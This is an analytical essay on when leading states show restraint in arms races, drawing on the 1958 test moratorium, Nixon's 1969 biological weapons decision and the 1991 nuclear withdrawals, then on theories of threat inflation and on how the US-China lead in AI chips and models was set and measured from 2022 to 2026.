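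In August 1958 scientists from both blocs, meeting in Geneva, agreed that a nuclear test ban could be policed. Eisenhower then offered, in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), to stop testing for a year while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated. He did not mention an American lead, but that proves little, because a president who wanted Soviet agreement would be unlikely to say that a halt would keep the Soviet Union behind.

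### Hidden tests and hidden preparations

The Soviet Union tested for a few more days after the talks opened on 31 October, and then all three countries stopped. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how arguments about cheating dominated the negotiations. The Geneva scientists had thought that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons (the force of 5,000 tons of TNT). According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume III*, new American data suggested that the same confidence was possible only at 20 kilotons and above. Burr and Montford note that this pessimism later proved mistaken, but for a time it increased the allowance for uncertainty, even though nobody had found a secret test.

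Khrushchev disliked the idea of foreign inspectors and later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His secrecy made it harder for Washington to trust a halt that was probably in its interest.

Eisenhower's formal promise expired at the end of 1959, but he did not resume testing. In March 1960 John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss, objected that the Soviets could cheat while the United States could not. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* shows that the president accepted the risk of a few small secret tests. He thought the Soviets would run a great risk of getting caught, and he pointed out that the United States already faced great risks "simply because we are in a cold war". He also wanted to limit any further moratorium on small underground tests to one year, or two at most.

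In July 1961 another scientific panel, under Wolfgang Panofsky, told President Kennedy that it did not know whether the Soviets had tested in secret. The Office of the Historian's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing* sets out what the panel expected in three situations:

| Who tests | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Neither country | The United States keeps some superiority for a time |
| Both countries | They reach about the same level fairly soon |
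| Only the Soviet Union, in secret | It could take the lead after three or four years of extensive testing |

The panel thought none of the proposed American tests was urgent, so Kennedy could wait. But at a National Security Council meeting on 8 August, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, complained that the country knew little about Soviet weapons. The CIA director replied that it knew much more than Lemnitzer supposed. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*, Kennedy said the United States "should clearly resume testing fairly soon", though he worried about the reaction at the United Nations. The moratorium might not have lasted much longer even if the Soviets had kept to it.

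The Nuclear Weapon Archive's history of the Soviet test programme lists November 1958 to August 1961 as a moratorium that the Soviets observed. On 31 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, Moscow announced that it would resume testing, and it began the next day. It carried out about 45 tests in 65 days, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. American officials had worried for almost three years about secret tests, but the greater danger was secret preparation for open ones. Time's *The Atom* reported that most experts thought the Soviets must have been preparing for at least a year. The United States, meanwhile, had dismantled much of its own testing organisation.

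Kennedy's *White House Statement Following the President's Meeting With the National Security Council* (1961), issued on the day of the Soviet announcement, described American nuclear weapons as "wholly adequate" for the country's defence. Five days later Kennedy ordered underground tests because, although he believed he had enough weapons, he would not hold back alone.

*Time* reported that few people in Washington doubted that the Soviets had badly cut the American lead, but the lead had not disappeared. Bethe and other weapons scientists who studied the Soviet tests found the designs highly sophisticated, but the Office of the Historian's *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group* shows that they thought the Soviets would need more tests to match American light warheads. In March 1962, Kennedy announced that the United States would resume atmospheric testing, but conceded that the Soviet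 series had not by itself given Moscow superiority.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

Nixon did not cite a technological lead to justify giving up biological weapons. Both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s, according to Tucker and Mahan's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009). *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the American programme as having finally succeeded, after 25 years of work, when Nixon ended it.

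The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* dates the order for a review of chemical and biological weapons to 28 May 1969. Nixon said in his statement of 25 November, reprinted in Dilemma X's *Remembering yesteryear* (2013), that no such review had taken place in over 15 years. Military planners struggled to find a good use for biological weapons. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, so they cannot stop an advancing army, and wind and sunlight make their effects hard to predict. An epidemic might also spread to friendly troops or civilians.

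The United States, the strongest nuclear power, already had a far more reliable way to retaliate than biological weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that if anyone used germs against America, it would reply with nuclear weapons. Officials also worried that by proving biological weapons worked, the United States could encourage poorer states to acquire a weapon that was much cheaper than a nuclear one and might threaten American cities. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the capability, but Laird, the defence secretary, favoured giving it up.

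Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union to do the same first. In February 1970 he extended the renunciation to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States destroyed its stockpile over about three years but continued research on defences.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but provided for no routine inspections. It then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme in secret. Much of the work took place in supposedly civilian institutes, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments suspected a violation but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.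 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

This was an almost complete failure of reciprocity, yet it is hard to identify much harm that it did to the United States. American germ weapons would not have protected anyone from Soviet ones. The United States could only have used them to threaten retaliation, which it could already do with nuclear weapons. A president might have hesitated to use nuclear weapons after an attack disguised as a natural outbreak, but he would also have needed to identify the attacker before retaliating with germs. The American arsenal had not discouraged the Soviets from running their own programme before 1969.

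The more plausible harm was to defence. Officials who believed the Soviets had given up biological weapons had less reason to spend on vaccines and detection, and the country could have suffered heavily for that in a war. They could have corrected this without making the weapons again. Nixon's decision did not depend on an accurate estimate of Soviet strength, so even a very bad estimate did not make it a mistake.

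### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced the first of the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and would remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Bush also cancelled several new missiles and took 450 older Minuteman missiles off alert, ahead of their removal under a treaty he had signed in July. Koch (2012), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, describes crews at 11 bases moving their bombers away from the alert areas the next day, which left no American bomber on alert for the first time in over 30 years.

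Bush challenged Moscow to respond, but most of the cuts did not depend on a response. Allied governments and the Soviet leadership learned of the plan only hours before the speech, according to Koch, who then worked on arms control on Bush's staff. Mikhail Gorbachev answered on 5 October with similar cuts in short-range weapons and took Soviet bombers off alert. Bush and Yeltsin each announced further measures in January 1992. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2018) reports that the American stockpile fell by 50 per cent between 1990 and 1994.

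Bush based his case more on the disappearance of the threat than on any American lead. By most estimates the Soviet Union still had more nuclear warheads in total than the United States. But its alliance in Eastern Europe had dissolved, its troops were going home, and a failed coup in August had left its government barely in control. Bush said a surprise Soviet invasion of Western Europe was no longer realistic. The shells and short-range missiles existed mainly to stop such an invasion, and many would have exploded on German soil.

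American officials also feared that the weakened Soviet Union might lose control of some of its thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, which were spread across republics about to become independent. By acting first, Bush gave Gorbachev a reason to bring the weapons back and lock them up. By May 1992 Russia had collected them from the other former republics.

The two governments acted quickly, but without agreeing to any inspections. The United States later complained that Russia had not fully kept its promises, and Russia retained many more short-range weapons than the United States. A treaty might have prevented some of these problems, but the previous one had taken nine years to negotiate, and the Soviet Union ceased to exist three months after Bush's speech.

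### Conditions for restraint

| | Did officials cite a lead? | Other main reasons | The rival's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Yes, in private | Foreign opinion and fallout | Stopped, then resumed in 1961 |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | No | Low military value, a nuclear substitute, danger of imitation | Expanded its programme in secret |
| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Not as the main reason | A collapsing rival, low military value, loose Soviet weapons | Promised similar cuts |

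In each case the president gave up something he thought he could do without. Eisenhower had just finished a large test series, Nixon had no convincing use for germ weapons, and the battle Bush's artillery shells were meant for was no longer likely. All three kept the nuclear forces on which American security mainly depended. Eisenhower had resisted larger missile programmes for much the same reason, believing that the United States already had enough.

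The moratorium is the best evidence against the claim that no lead is ever enough, because officials openly argued among themselves that they should stop while they were ahead. But they wanted to preserve their lead, and they supported a halt partly because they expected to lose it if they continued. They were not offering to give up any of their superiority in return for safety, and even this kind of restraint required a rival to stop too.

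These three examples were chosen because a leader held back, so they cannot show how often leaders do so. All three are American and come from a period when nuclear weapons made it easier to give up other things. They disprove the claim that a leading state never holds back without a treaty, but they cannot establish which condition mattered most, since several were present each time. Identifying it would also require cases where the same conditions existed and the leader went ahead anyway. The hydrogen bomb is one such case. Oppenheimer's committee had pointed to the atomic stockpile as a substitute in 1949, but Truman still chose to build the new weapon.

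## How scholars explain inflated threats and rising standards

In 1949 Oppenheimer's committee and the supporters of the hydrogen bomb considered the same atomic stockpile and disagreed about whether it was enough. Political scientists have several explanations for why leading states so often decide that they need more. Some argue that a state is right to want a larger margin because it cannot predict the future. Others blame the organisations that benefit from fear, or the effects of power on the mind. Scholars developed most of these explanations after the Cold War. They conflict only partly, because some explain why governments exaggerate a threat, while others explain why a government that estimates the threat accurately might still raise its standard.

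### How much power is enough?

Realist scholars think states compete for power mainly because no world government protects them. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the American realist John Mearsheimer argued that great powers keep seeking more power until they dominate their region. In *Mearsheimer's World*, Snyder (2002) contrasts this with the view of Kenneth Waltz, an earlier realist who thought sensible leaders would want only an "appropriate" amount. Mearsheimer replied that nobody can calculate the appropriate amount, and that what is enough today may be too little tomorrow. Great powers therefore want a surplus to cover miscalculations and surprises.

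If Mearsheimer is right, a government can keep raising the lead it requires without being dishonest or panicking, because it may know exactly how strong its rival is today and still not know how strong the rival will be in ten years. Lewis Strauss reasoned similarly in 1949, when he asked for the most potent weapons American technology could devise.

Snyder argues that Mearsheimer's stated assumptions do not establish that states will pursue power endlessly. Waltz could accept nearly all of them, such as that states put survival first and cannot be sure of one another's intentions. Mearsheimer must also assume that states value security far above the other things they could have instead. Snyder suggests treating security as the probability that nobody will threaten a state's core interests. Suppose one new weapon raises that probability from 80 to 90 per cent, and the next raises it only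 from 90 to 92. A state with other uses for its money might buy the first weapon and stop there. Mearsheimer thinks a state with a marked advantage is more likely to keep seeking power, because it has both the capability and the incentive.

Mearsheimer accepts that great powers wait when expansion would do them more harm than good. His theory can therefore accommodate Eisenhower's refusal to build the missile force that the air force wanted, but this exception also makes the theory harder to test. The theory is mostly about gaining territory, and a lead in technology may work differently. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, Mearsheimer (2026) still describes great-power competition as endemic.

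Defensive realists think that states often have enough security already and can lose some of it by seeking more. They emphasise the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that the problem is milder when defending is easier than attacking, and when states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. He also expected more cooperation when a state loses little if the other side cheats. Nixon was in that position when he gave up biological weapons, because he could fall back on nuclear ones. Charles Glaser argued in the 1990s that a state can look after itself by cooperating with a rival.

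In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera argues that war is more likely when conquest is easy. He found that the outbreak of wars in Europe since 1789 matched leaders' beliefs about the ease of conquest very closely, but its actual ease only loosely. Nuclear weapons should have made the superpowers feel much safer, because each could cheaply keep enough weapons to devastate the other even after the worst attack. But their leaders were slow to understand this, he writes, and "competed far harder" than their circumstances warranted.

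Van Evera admits that some of his data are sketchy, and *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* notes that critics doubt whether this kind of theory is useful at all. Van Evera also argues that states can be too calm. In his account of the 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union underestimated how much an attacker could achieve, so they feared German expansion less than they should have and did too little to stop it.

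Defensive realism gives good reason to think that extending a secure technological lead may do more harm than good. It does not by itself explain why leaders so often failed to notice that they were already safe.

### Insuring against the unknown

Even a government that rejects Mearsheimer's theory can reasonably prepare for a stronger rival than it expects. It can work out how much stronger with a simple rule from economics, which a newspaper seller can also use to decide how many copies to order.

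Suppose a government must choose a level of preparation, *q*, before it knows how large the threat will be. Every unit by which it falls short has one cost, and every unit it turns out not to need has another. If the government adds one more unit, it avoids the cost of too little when the threat is greater than *q*, and pays the cost of too much when it is not. It should keep adding units until the two expected amounts are equal:

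**cost of too little × P(threat > q) = cost of too much × P(threat ≤ q)**

The two probabilities add up to 1, so this becomes:

**P(threat ≤ q) = cost of too little / (cost of too little + cost of too much)**

If falling short is nine times as harmful as overshooting, the government should prepare for a threat large enough that the actual threat has only a 10 per cent chance of exceeding it. The table models the threat as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100. The standard deviation measures the government's uncertainty, and about two-thirds of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the mean.

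| Cost of too little to cost of too much | Chance that preparations are enough | *q* if standard deviation is 30 | *q* if standard deviation is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 120 | 167 |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 138 | 228 |
| 99 to 1 | 99% | 170 | 333 |

At a ratio of nine to one and an expected threat of 100 units, the allowance for uncertainty is 38 units when the government knows its rival fairly well and 128 when it does not. The second figure is only a rough guide because the wider curve behind it includes negative threat levels, which are impossible. McNamara's planners followed a looser version of this logic when they prepared for a "greater-than-expected threat".

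The top row of the table shows that uncertainty justifies no allowance when the two errors are equally harmful. The argument for insurance depends on how many times worse one error is than the other, which officials seldom state.

The rule also assumes that the threat does not react to what the leader builds. Suppose the expected threat starts at 100 units, and the rival adds half a unit for every unit the leader builds above 100. If the standard deviation is 30 and a shortfall is nine times as bad as an equal surplus, the leader wants to stay 38 units above the expected threat. It builds to 138, the rival responds, and the buildup continues until the leader has 177 units and the expected threat is 138. If the rival matches every additional unit in full, the buildup never ends. Defensive realists have this kind of response in mind when they warn that overreach provokes rivals.

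The rule, as governments usually apply it, also leaves out the dangers of the technology itself, such as accidents. Suppose these dangers raise the loss from building too much from 1 to 27, while the loss from building too little stays at 9. The government should then accept a 75 per cent chance of falling short. It should prepare for a threat of 80 if the standard deviation is 30, but only 33 if it is 100, so greater uncertainty becomes a reason to build less. These figures are invented, but anyone who uses the insurance argument for a dangerous technology needs to show that building too little would still cause a greater loss than building too much.

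### Who benefits from a larger threat

The people who advise a government on how bad a shortfall would be often stand to gain from spending to prevent it. In the Cato Institute chapter on threat inflation, the political scientist Benjamin Friedman argues that defence policies tend to have concentrated benefits and diffuse costs. A $10 billion programme, for example, might cost each of 100 million households $100 and support 20,000 jobs. Few households would study missile design to save $100, but the firms, towns and military units that receive the money would hire experts and argue for the programme.

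Friedman expects the response to a threat to depend on how the resulting policy distributes its costs and benefits.

| | Diffuse costs | Concentrated costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated benefits** | Expensive, aggressive policy | Controversy and a more balanced response |
| **Diffuse benefits** | Indifference | Little response |

Defence is especially prone to this problem because information about threats is expensive and often secret. Most of it comes from the government or from analysts with ties to it, and reporters who want access have reason not to offend their sources. Organisations that grew to fight one danger also outlast it. Friedman suggests they may warn more loudly as the danger fades, because they then have to defend their budgets.

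A more hopeful theory is that groups with rival interests correct one another, as the army and navy did when they disputed the air force's missile forecasts. Friedman thinks this check is usually weak. Defence budgets rise more often than they fall, and since the Kennedy years each American service has received about the same share. The services can therefore gain more by arguing for a larger total than by attacking one another's claims. He expects more scepticism when budgets are tight, after an unpopular war, or when a president wants to cut military spending.

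Friedman also thinks that American power encourages leaders to exaggerate threats. Foreign policy mistakes rarely endanger Americans at home, so the country can pursue ambitious goals without worrying much about the consequences. Leaders who want those goals for other reasons, such as spreading democracy, present them as necessary for safety because people are more likely to support a policy if they feel threatened.

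In a 2004 article, Kaufmann asked a narrower question: why the marketplace of ideas, in which democratic debate is expected to favor true claims over false ones, failed before the Iraq war. He pointed to the president's control of intelligence and authority in foreign affairs, the weakness of the press and the opposition, and the shock of the 11 September 2001 attacks. Some of these conditions were temporary, but Friedman sees failure as the normal state of the market for security, at least in peacetime.

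This theory explains the air force's high missile forecasts well. It explains the mid-1960s less well, when forecasts were too low even though the same services and contractors had the same interests. Friedman expects military organisations to neglect threats that do not suit their usual work, but Soviet ICBMs suited the air force perfectly. Interests probably explain more about which weapons a government buys than about what its analysts believe.

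### Does power make people more fearful?

Some exaggeration may be sincere. In 2007 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued that common mental biases favour hawks, advisers who prefer tougher policies. For example, people tend to blame a rival's behaviour on its character and overlook the pressures it faces. They also take large risks to avoid a loss. Kahneman and Renshon also included overconfidence, which can make an enemy look weaker than it is, so a hawkish bias does not always inflate a threat.

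The political scientist John Mueller suggested adding another bias, overestimating weak enemies. Kahneman and Renshon replied that they had no psychological explanation for it. Pomeroy (2025) proposes in *The Damocles Delusion* that people overestimate weak enemies because they feel stronger than them. Psychologists have found that powerful people, who depend less on others, pay less attention to them and rely more on instinct, stereotypes and existing beliefs. Pomeroy argues that in international politics these habits make other countries look more hostile.

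He tested the idea in several ways. In his main experiments, people imagined leading a country whose neighbour was developing, or might be developing, nuclear weapons. Everyone read that a nuclear-armed neighbour would have a 10 per cent chance of eventually attacking. Leaders of a much stronger country had a 90 per cent chance of stopping the programme by force, leaders of an equally strong one 10 per cent, and leaders of a much weaker one 5 per cent.

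| Sample | Design | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 880 adults in Beijing, 2021 | Random assignment to lead a stronger or an equal country | Leading the stronger country raised perceived threat by 0.25 and support for an attack by 0.26, both on scales from 0 to 10 |
| 1,434 adults in the US, 2024 | Random assignment to lead a stronger, equal or weaker country | Compared with leading the weaker country, leading the stronger one raised belief in the neighbour's aggressive intentions by 0.24 and fear that other countries would also build nuclear weapons by 0.15, on seven-point scales; it raised support for an attack by 1.21 on a ten-point scale |
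| Adults in the US | Random assignment to read that American power had risen or fallen over ten years | Those who read that it had risen agreed more that the US faces many threats, by 0.33 |
| Adults in the US | Some answered questions about a future Taiwan crisis under time pressure | Time pressure made people more likely to see China as a serious threat |
| 245 members of the Russian elite, 2020 | Reanalysis of interviews in Moscow | A one-unit rise in an index of belief in Russia's growing power more than doubled the odds of calling the US a threat; perceived threats from NATO and Ukraine each rose by 0.18 |
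| 300 volumes of American foreign policy documents, 1945–88 | Computer analysis of which words occur near each other in 142 million words | Words for American strength were more closely associated with Soviet, Chinese and Viet Cong threats than words for American weakness were |

These studies use very different methods, and none found that power made people feel safer. But the experimental effects on perceived threat are small. The American experiment found a much larger effect on support for an attack, and someone with a 90 per cent chance of success has good reason to favour one without feeling more afraid. Pomeroy attributes 77 per cent of that effect to intuitive thinking, but one of his measures of intuition asked whether risky military action now would be better than possible losses later. Agreeing could be a sensible calculation for the leader of the stronger country.

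The experiments also cannot show whether anyone exaggerated the threat. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear attack has no correct score on a scale from 0 to 10, so the leaders of strong countries may have been too worried or the others too calm. Pomeroy defines "inflation" as more fear than standard theories of international relations predict, which is a different test from Kaufmann's.

The evidence from real elites is correlational. A Russian official who trusts what the government tells him may believe both that Russia is growing stronger and that enemies surround it. Pomeroy controlled for membership of the ruling party, which only partly accounts for that trust. American officials may also have mentioned their country's strength near a threat simply because they were discussing how to meet it. Earlier experiments by other researchers had mixed results, and in one, people on the stronger side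 perceived less military threat. The American forecasts of the mid-1960s also fit this theory poorly, because the agencies underestimated Soviet plans when the American lead was very large.

If Pomeroy is even partly right, leaders who plan to gain a safe lead first and show restraint afterwards might feel more threatened once they have the lead. He warns that a greater sense of American power would probably increase American fear of China.

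### When better information makes a race safer

Better information can make things worse in a race to develop a dangerous technology, even though it seems like the natural remedy for exaggerated fear. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a mathematical model to identify when this happens.

Two states compete to build a powerful military technology, such as an advanced AI system or a biological weapon. Each has a research capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. State 1's chance of winning is:

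**P(state 1 wins) = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))**

Here *m* is the race's decisiveness, or how reliably better performance leads to victory. A state whose performance is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 55 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if it is 5, and 98 per cent if it is 20. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *η* if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *η* is enmity. When enmity is close to 1, a safe win by the rival is almost as bad as a disaster.

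Emery-Xu and his co-authors compare a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart can relax, because the leader is likely to win anyway and the laggard gains little by cutting corners, but states that learn they are close have a strong reason to sacrifice safety. In the main example, which sets enmity at 0.9, public information makes the race safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. States that do not know their own capability are never more reckless than states that know only their own, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help.

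The model specifies exactly how large a lead must be in one extreme case. If both capabilities are public and the slightest advantage in performance guarantees victory, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Because the leader wins, the chance of disaster is 1 minus its safety level.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.9 | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.5 |
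|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |

In this case the required margin equals the enmity between the two states. A leader can reach it by getting further ahead or by making defeat less frightening for both sides. Contrary to Mearsheimer's argument, some lead is large enough. However, the race happens only once, and neither state can increase its capability. A leader that expects another race next year has more reason to keep trying to extend its lead.

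The model's results also depend on its assumptions that the states cannot spy, bluff or decide what to reveal, and that both know how decisive the race is. In a second version, where the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both states take less care because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues apply their model to the missile race of the 1950s and suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous build-up by credibly revealing its capabilities. That may be true of the first few years, but the United States kept building after satellites showed that it was ahead. The wartime atomic project is a better example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. Governments became more secretive and hurried as success became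 more certain, although the war would have pushed them that way anyway.

In related models, the size of the gap between rivals also affects how they behave. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, whether the two can avoid a race depends partly on the size of the gap, so both governments would need a fairly good idea of how large it is.

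## How large a lead the United States wants in chips and AI, and how it is measured, 2022–2026

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should seek a larger lead in computer chips. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said American export controls had followed a "sliding scale", under which the country needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic chips, which process data, and memory chips, which store it.

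Under the sliding scale, the United States aimed to keep a fixed lead over China, counted in generations of chips. Each time American firms brought out a new generation, Washington could let them sell an older one to China and still keep the same lead. The new standard did not define how large a lead would be enough, much like the standard Lewis Strauss had proposed in 1949.

Sullivan justified the change by arguing that better computing was driving advances in almost every science and in military modernisation, and that the United States faced a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership". He raised the required margin without giving a new estimate of how far behind China was or claiming that the existing lead had shrunk. He also pointed to the controls imposed on Russia that year as proof that export restrictions could wear down an adversary's forces over time. By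 this reasoning, the United States could extend its lead by slowing its rival as well as by advancing.

### Export rules as a statement of the required lead

Three weeks after the speech, on 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. It scored AI chips by multiplying the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Chips that scored 4,800 or more and had very fast connections to other chips needed a licence, which the department would normally refuse. That score was roughly the level of the A100, which the American company Nvidia had introduced in 2020.

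The limit did not rise as chips improved, so the gap between Nvidia's best chip and the best one it could freely sell to China would widen with each generation.

| Nvidia chip | First shipped | Approximate score | Multiple of the 2022 limit | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 5,000 | 1.0 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 3.3 | Restricted from October 2022 |
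| H20 | 2024 | 2,400 | 0.5 | Allowed, stopped in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| H200 | 2024 | 15,800 | 3.3 | Open to approved buyers from January 2026 |
| B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 7.5 | Left out of the January 2026 permission |

Nvidia responded by selling China versions of its restricted chips with slower connections. In October 2023 the department stopped using connection speed as a test, which brought those versions under the restrictions, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 to meet the new limits. In December 2024 the department added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. In its last days the Biden administration issued a rule limiting AI chip exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

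In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them again that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the decision, saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Also that summer, the administration published an AI Action Plan that opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

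In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 scored more than six times as high as the H20 on the Commerce Department's measure of computing power. A January 2026 rule then replaced the usual refusal with a case-by-case review for chips scoring below 21,000, over four times the 2022 limit. The rule also capped sales of any such chip to China at half the amount shipped to American customers, which set a two-to-one ratio as the standard for that chip.

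The standard for a secure lead in chips rose from 2022 to early 2025 and had fallen a long way by January 2026. The H200 was one generation behind the chips Nvidia was then selling and two behind those it planned to introduce later that year. This was close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned. The administration had not said that the American lead was secure, and its arguments were about revenue and keeping China on American technology. It also did not intend to slow American AI, so the lower standard for chips did not amount to restraint.

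The rules also left a large gap because American law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use, so a Chinese company can rent restricted chips in another country. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, cites a report that the Chinese firms Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models this way in South-East Asia. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. Lambert (2026), *Podcast #21*, was still discussing the "remote access loophole" on 2 December.

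### Points on a test

Export rules set limits for hardware, but officials who talk about the AI race usually mean the quality of the finished models. The simplest measure is the difference between two models' scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. Stanford describes this gap of 39 points, or 2.7 per cent, as having "effectively closed", and the gap is the basis for the headline that China had "nearly erased" America's lead.

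The percentage means very little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6 per cent although neither model had changed. The share of votes is a more useful measure. In a chess-style rating system, a 39-point lead means winning about 56 per cent of the time. Arena's users therefore slightly preferred the American model on the sort of questions they asked, which may be much easier than the work that worries governments. Stanford HAI also reports evidence that companies can tune their models to do well on Arena.

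A harder set of tests produced different results a few weeks later. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, evaluated a leading Chinese model in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (1 May 2026). Some of the model's results appear below, beside those of GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
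|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| Abstract puzzles, partly secret | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Rewriting programs in another language, secret | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 39 |

Part of the variation between tests is real, since a model can be better at mathematics than at hacking. But scores also bunch together when a test is too easy. CAISI allows for this with a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

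**P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

The centre then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800. This 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high on any task, but the gap in success rates varies widely with the task's difficulty.

| Task | DeepSeek's chance | GPT-5.5's chance | Gap in points |
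|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 1% | 11% | 10 |
| Middling | 50% | 93% | 43 |
| Easy | 95% | 99.6% | 5 |

A small gap on an easy test can thus hide a large difference in ability. For the same reason, a single set of tests is a poor guide to several years of progress. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call every benchmark "a product of a particular era". Once the leading models solve almost every problem in a benchmark, their rivals appear to catch up even if the leaders are still improving.

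CAISI's method has weaknesses. It gives equal weight to five fields but uses only one test each for two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek did badly on both, and they make up two-fifths of the result. CAISI is also part of a government competing with China. However, it chose its tests before seeing the results, while DeepSeek chose which tests to publish. CAISI also reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported for the science questions.

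### Months behind

A lag in months is easier to understand than a score. Evaluators measure the time between the release of a rival's new model and the release of the leader's first model that was as good. The result depends on which tests they use. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier, but on the tests in DeepSeek's own report, it matched American models released about two months earlier.

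The measured lead also depends on how the evaluator treats the time between releases, as the pseudonymous writer scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose the leader releases models that score 100 in January, 110 in May and 120 in September, and its rival releases one in September that scores 107. The rival is eight months behind if the evaluator counts from the last model it has passed, and four months behind if the evaluator counts from the first it has not. A straight line through the leader's scores would reach 107 in late March, for a lag of a little over five months. None of these methods is wrong, so an official who wants to report a larger or smaller lead can choose among them.

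Lags also grow between releases. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculates that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public American model when its developer published it on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed. The lag will grow by a day each day until a rival releases a better model, when it may drop by weeks. Newspapers that report the lag just after a Chinese release will tend to find it small.

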